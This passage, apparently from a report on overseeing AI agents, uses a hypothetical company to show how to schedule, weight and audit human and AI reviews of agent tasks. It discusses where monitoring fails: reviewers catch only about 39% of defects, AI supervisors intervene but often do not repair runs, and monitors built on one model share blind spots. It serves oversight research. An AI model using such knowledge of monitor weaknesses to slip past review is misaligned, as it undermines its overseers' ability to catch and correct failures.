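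| Severe failure | The rate for the class, and for tasks that share the cause | One more failure in class D raises its estimated rate by 59% |

After a month without a severe failure, class D's estimated failure rate falls by only 4%. A failure in class C would raise that class's estimate by 37%, but class D's would still be about eight times higher. The company should therefore not move all its reviewers to class C just because the latest failure happened there.

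That calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested this assumption with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

rate at time t = baseline rate + sum of the remaining effects of past incidents

Yan and colleagues fitted the model to recorded coding sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. Including information about earlier errors improved the predictions, making the timing of each error about a fifth more likely under the model, on average. Predictions also improved on a second collection of 950 runs of various tasks. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, partly because they had tried other versions of the model first and the error labels were provisional.

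Most of the errors were ordinary, such as trying to open a file in the wrong place, so they don't show that severe failures cluster. They are still a reason to review the rest of a run sooner once the agent has made a mistake. After a severe failure, the company should also suspend the permission involved until it knows the cause. If a broken template has just sent a damaging message, pausing the template will prevent more harm than reviewing two-fifths of its messages.

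### Evidence for the whole process

No study of AI agents published since mid-2025 seems to have built a review schedule from incident records and task summaries and then tested whether it reduced severe failures. Yan and colleagues come closest. They use past incidents to decide when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand control back, but they tested these decisions only in simulations.

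Other fields have come closer. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), some workers had an algorithm's help in deciding which families to investigate. They became more likely to investigate families whose children had recent injuries or a higher predicted risk of future harm, and the children's outcomes improved. Surprisingly, the workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores from the algorithm, so the improvement evidently did not come simply from following its ranking. OSHA's random inspections give good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but Johnson and colleagues calculated the gains from better targeting afterwards, and OSHA did not test that targeting in practice.

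Chicago's food inspections show the risk of measuring success by the number of problems found. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) reports that the share of inspections finding critical violations rose after 2015, when the city began using forecasts to schedule them. But inspections are meant to reduce violations, and the share also rose for inspections prompted by complaints. Inspectors may also have been stricter with restaurants scheduled early. Inspections targeted by a different system, FINDER, found violations 52% of the time, compared with 23% for routine inspections. But there were only 132 of them, so they found violations about 70 times, while the 9,495 routine inspections did so more than 2,000 times.

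The invented company couldn't settle the question by counting severe failures. Its reviews would reduce the expected number in class D from 0.82 a year to 0.59. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 210 years with the reviews and 210 without them. This may be one reason nobody has published such a study.

A trial with planted cases would be much quicker. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) outlines a hospital trial design that the company could adapt. A hospital first compares a targeted treatment with usual care in a randomised trial, then runs a second trial to compare choosing patients by risk with choosing them by expected benefit. The company could begin by choosing class D tasks for review at random in some weeks and by review value in others. With random choice, reviewers should stop about 28%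 of the planted cases, because they would see two-fifths of them and catch 70% of those. With 350 planted cases for each method, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 38%. It could then compare ranking by review value with ranking by risk in the same way.

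## Learning from reviews without being misled by them

After each month of reviews, the company will use the results to update its estimates and plan the next month's reviews. The results can mislead it because reviewers find failures only in the cases they check, and they miss some of the failures in those cases.

### How targeting can hide its own mistakes

Suppose two kinds of supplier payment, X and Y, each have near misses in 1% of tasks. The company divides 1,000 reviews between them in proportion to last month's near misses, which happened to be six for X and four for Y. It therefore reviews 600 X payments and 400 Y payments, and on average finds six and four near misses again, so X keeps looking more dangerous even though both kinds have the same near-miss rate.

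Comparing rates instead of counts solves this problem, since six in 600 and four in 400 are both 1%. But rates don't help if the company gives all 1,000 reviews to X. Reviewers would then find about ten near misses in X and none in Y, and Y could become much worse without anyone noticing.

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur and send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) cites earlier studies which found that these systems send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and proves in a mathematical model why this feedback loop occurs. Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop, because they enter the data wherever the patrols are, but they don't remove it. Correcting the data that the software learns from removes it in the model. The proof doesn't show how strong the loop is in any particular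 city. Customer complaints and alerts from the company's bank resemble residents' reports, so the company should record them separately from what its reviewers find.

Insurers have a similar problem when they look for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the claims most likely to be fraudulent may never learn what fraud looks like in other claims. The paper also describes a compromise in which the insurer chooses claims at random but gives those more likely to be fraudulent a higher chance of selection.

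Measuring what a targeted search misses requires checking a sample of what it rejected. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI software, did this after filtering a large set of bug reports. Two people checked 600 rejected reports and found four that the filter should have kept. Scaled up to all the rejected reports, this implies about 45 missed faults, with a 95% interval of 14 to 111. That interval implies that the filter caught between 70% and 95% of the relevant faults.

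### A random share of reviews

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes two kinds of audit that the US tax authority runs. Operational audits target returns that are likely to understate the tax owed, while research audits use a random sample to estimate how common non-compliance is. Data from the research audits also help train one of the systems that select returns for operational audits. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and take no account of where non-compliance is known to be high.

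The company can pursue both aims by reviewing 1,800 random class D tasks and 200 random tasks from the other three classes each month. By the combined estimates, taking 200 monthly reviews away from class D would let through only about one extra severe failure every 44 years.

To estimate the number of near misses in all tasks, the company has to correct for the different chances of review. If πᵢ is the probability that it would review task i, then

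estimated near misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, added up over the near misses found

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It uses the same idea as importance sampling weights, and it is right on average if every task has some chance of review and reviewers recognise every near miss.

Suppose reviewers find nine near misses in class D and one in the other classes. Their definition of a near miss includes mistakes the agent corrected itself, so near misses are much more common here than in the earlier examples.

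| Tasks | Number a month | Reviews | Near misses found | Weight of each | Estimated near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class D | 5,000 | 1,800 | 9 | 2.78 | 25 |
| Classes A to C | 995,000 | 200 | 1 | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 10 | | 5,000 |

Class D has 90% of the near misses found but only 0.5% of the estimated total. The observed rate is the same in both groups, at one in 200. A manager who looked only at the ten reports would wrongly conclude that most near misses occur in class D.

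The total of 5,000 is very uncertain, because nearly all of it comes from one near miss. If reviewers had not found it, the estimate would have been 25, and if they had found one more like it, the estimate would have been 9,975. The 95% interval for classes A to C runs from about 130 to 28,000 near misses a month.

The company should not move its reviewers out of class D on this evidence. At these rates, class D would have 300 near misses a year and the other classes about 60,000. Over the past year, class D had one severe failure and the others had three, so severe failures seem far more common relative to near misses in class D. But the company should look closely at the one near miss from the other classes. If it was a lookup that almost exposed customer records, for example, the company should review more lookups with the same access.

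### What 200 random reviews can establish

If the 200 random reviews found no near misses, the rule of three would put the near-miss rate in classes A to C below about 1.5%. There could still be almost 15,000 near misses a month. After a year of finding none, the company would have done 2,400 reviews, and the bound would fall to 0.125%.

Severe failures are much rarer than this. Three failures in classes A to C occurred in 11.94 million tasks, so reviewing 200 random tasks a month would turn up one about every 1,700 years. The random share can help calibrate estimates of near misses, but estimates of the severe failure rate still have to come from the combined evidence.

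The company can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing how many to take from each class. A simple random sample of 200 tasks would include only about nine from class C. If the company instead reviewed 50 tasks from class A, 50 from class B and 100 from class C, each near miss found in class C would represent an estimated 450 near misses in that class. The disadvantage is that each one found in class A would represent an estimated 14,000.

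*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, gives a worked example of this kind of weighting. A second reader checked 122 of 591 papers that the survey had excluded, with at least two from each of 41 categories, and found seven mistakes. The unweighted error rate is 7/122, or 5.7%. But the minimum of two gave small categories too much influence, so the survey weighted each category by its size:

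estimated rate = Σ (N_h/N) × (k_h/n_h)

The estimated mistake rate among excluded papers was 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. This estimate weights the mistake rate among the papers checked in each category by that category's share of all excluded papers.

Weighting works only if the company knows the selection probabilities. If reviewers picked the 1,800 class D tasks that looked most dangerous, the remaining 3,200 would probably contain fewer near misses per task, and the estimate of 25 would be too high. If reviewers could skip dull tasks in the random sample, nobody could calculate the right weights. Reviewers may also review a task more carefully if they know a risk score has flagged it. *TensorBound* avoided this by not telling its reviewers why each record was in the sample or what the model had decided about it.

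### Comprehension audits

Random selection is more likely to catch failures when they are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check for AI developers whose models write most of their code. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or software and asks the people responsible for it to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, the developer must pause any release that depends on that work until they can.

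If a fraction f of all pieces of work would fail such an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With f at 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. For severe failures in class D, which occur at a combined rate of one in 73,000 tasks, it would require about 338,000 reviews, which means reviewing every class D task for more than five and a half years.

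Finding a failure is also much easier than estimating how common failures are. If one of 17 audits fails, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.15% to 29%. If all 17 pass, the rate could still be as high as 16%. This precision may be enough for Bodkin and colleagues' purpose, because they intend one failure to trigger closer scrutiny and are mainly concerned with a general loss of understanding.

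The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every one. If one team produced most of the poorly understood work, a few audits of other teams could easily miss that work. If auditors recognised only half of the failures, 17 audits would give a 90% chance of finding one, and 35 would give a 99% chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to follow warning signs when failures are less common. They recommend choosing some audits at random or by organisational unit, so that results are comparable over time. Auditors may drop a targeted audit after reading the documents, but they must go ahead with any audit in the random share. The company could adopt this rule for its own random reviews. Bodkin and colleagues only propose these audits and do not test whether they improve understanding or prevent harm.

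### Choosing extra tests to fill gaps in the logs

Past logs can have gaps even if the company reviews them perfectly. If a new agent often cancels and reissues payments and the old one never did, no amount of old data will show how well the new agent does this.

CAD, a method by Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, chooses extra test runs, or probes, to fill such gaps. It measures how badly the available data match the new agent's behaviour:

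mismatch = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a)

Here d(s,a) is the share of time the new agent would spend taking action a in situation s, and q(s,a) is the corresponding share in the combined logs and probes. The mismatch is 1 when the shares match perfectly and becomes very large when the new agent often does something the data rarely contain.

Suppose the new agent would reissue payments in 20% of its steps, but only 1% of the 1,000 logged steps are reissues. The mismatch is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or about 4.6. If testers add 100 steps in which the agent reissues a payment, the share of reissues rises to 10% and the mismatch falls to 1.1. Li and colleagues show that an upper limit on the estimate's error is proportional to the mismatch divided by the amount of data, so these 100 steps would lower that limit more than 3,000 extra logged steps would.

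A probe usually can't start in the middle of a task, so testers have to reach the situation they want to test through earlier steps. CAD therefore estimates from the logs how actions lead from one situation to another. It then designs the probes that would reduce the mismatch most, runs some of them and updates its estimates. After three such rounds in the experiments, it weights all the data to estimate the new agent's average performance.

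Li and colleagues compared CAD with probes that took partly or wholly random actions, and with running the new agent. In a small simulated maze, 100 logged runs alone gave an average squared error of 8.8. Adding five probes reduced it to 8.5 with random actions, 0.74 with the new agent and 0.085 with CAD. With 200 probes, running the new agent did almost as well as CAD (0.006 against 0.004). In a driving simulator that used recorded traffic, 1,000 logged trips gave a typical error of 0.038. Adding 50 probes reduced it to 0.023 with the new agent and 0.011 with CAD. But with 500 logged trips and 100 probes, running the new agent did slightly better than CAD.

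CAD therefore helps most when each test is expensive and the old and new agents behave differently. It estimates average performance, and Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. It also requires the probability of each of the new agent's possible actions, which is much harder to obtain for an agent that writes messages and code than for one that chooses among four moves. For the company, CAD's most useful idea is probably to list the actions that the new agent takes often and the old logs rarely contain, then test those in a sandbox.

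### Failures that reviewers overlook

All these estimates are too low if reviewers miss failures. If they recognise a share d of near misses and raise no false alarms, then

true rate = recorded rate / d

With d at 40%, the 25 near misses in class D become about 63. The bound from 200 clean random reviews rises from 1.5% to 3.75%. False alarms have the opposite effect. If reviewers wrongly report a share f of harmless tasks, the correction becomes

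true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (d − f)

With a recorded rate of 0.5%, d at 40% and f at 0.1%, the true rate is about 1%, which implies 50 near misses a month in class D. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), a study of rooftop solar panel registers, makes a similar correction using error rates from a checked sample. It also includes the uncertainty in those rates in its final estimate, and the company should do the same.

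A value of 40% for d is close to what Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects for which results were available, or 39%.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had found it: 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 when they missed it. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they found the defect.

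Participants checked the code beyond the required automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 and produced evidence of the defect in 35. In five of those 35 cases, they did not recognise what the evidence meant. A reviewer of class D payments could similarly confirm that an invoice adds up without checking whether the supplier's bank details have changed. A form with a field for that specific check would probably help more than a box marked "approved".

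Detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the tasks, so no single value of d would suit the company's work. Experience with Python seemed to help, but frequent use of AI agents did not seem to. Real reviewers may do worse because defects were unusually common in this study, appearing in two-thirds of the agent's solutions. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. That comparison involves few people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

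*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents for long periods weakens the skills supervisors need. It also cites evidence that people who receive many approval requests stop reading them carefully, and that people tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. If d, the share of problems that reviewers catch, fell from 80% to 40% over a year, recorded near misses would halve and the agents would seem safer even if they had not changed. The company should therefore measure d regularly with planted cases rather than infer it from reviewers' confidence.

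### Catching a bad run and repairing it

A reviewer who correctly stops a run may still fail to fix it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with AI supervisors in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent emails. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run, after which the agent continued on its own.

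To measure the effect of each intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the run to the same point and continued it ten times, five with the replacement action and five with the original. The difference in success rates excludes cases where the agent would have recovered anyway.

Five supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs but raised the success rate in those runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. They also interrupted one to eight of the successful runs, though this did little harm. A company that counted interventions would conclude that its supervisors caught nearly every failure, even though most of the failures still happened.

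This measure is too strict for a forged invoice, where holding the payment is enough. But it is fair for work where someone has to correct the mistake, for example by sending the right refund. The supervisors were models, not people, and the mix of runs was unrealistic, since 71% were heading for failure.

How well a model explained failures did not reliably predict how well it prevented them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it could read a whole run and knew the run had failed, but by only 31 points when it watched the same runs live. In most of its live interventions, it told the agent to read another record, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two conditions. The company should therefore test its approvers on tasks in progress rather than on old incident reports.

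Reviewers who step in during a run can often find evidence of an error before the run fails. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence that the agent had made an error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgments, so the percentages are approximate.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

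The company can also estimate d by having two people review the same tasks without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds n₁ near misses, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. The first reviewer found m of the second reviewer's n₂ cases, so m/n₂ is an estimate of the first reviewer's detection rate. Dividing n₁ by this rate gives the total number of near misses:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

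This is the calculation used earlier to estimate the number of agent incidents from two public collections. When the counts are small, a corrected version by Chapman is better:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this version to two automatic searches of 2,000 prediction markets. One search found 49 relevant markets, the other found 56, and 30 were on both lists. The estimated total is (50 × 57)/31 − 1, or about 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The searches found 75 between them, so they probably missed about 16.

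Suppose a second person reviews the company's 1,800 class D tasks and finds eight near misses, four of which are among the first reviewer's nine. The estimated total in those tasks is (10 × 9)/5 − 1, or 17. Together the reviewers found 13, so they probably missed about four. The standard error is about 3.5, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from the 13 already found to about 24. Scaling the estimate of 17 up from 1,800 tasks to 5,000 gives about 47 near misses a month in class D, instead of the 25 given by the first reviewer's count alone.

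The method assumes that both reviewers judge the same tasks, that their matches are correct, and that a near miss found by one reviewer is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. The last assumption is often wrong, because some near misses are harder for everyone to see. Suppose there are 40 near misses, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer spots 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 18 and they have 13 in common, so the simple formula estimates a total of 18 × 18/13, or about 25. Together they have found 23, so the estimate implies that they missed about 2, when they actually missed 17.

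Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions by people and language models about which papers to include in a review. Seven of the 316 eligible papers were each selected in only one set, always by a person. But the researchers could confirm a paper's eligibility only if at least one of the original screenings had selected it, so the comparison could not show how many eligible papers everyone had missed. Two AI monitors built on the same model would be an especially poor pair for estimating how many failures both had missed.

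The company can check for shared blind spots by planting subtle cases among the tasks that both reviewers see. If both miss the same 15 of 20 planted cases, the estimate of 17 near misses is probably much too low for failures of that kind, even if the two reviewers' lists agree closely.
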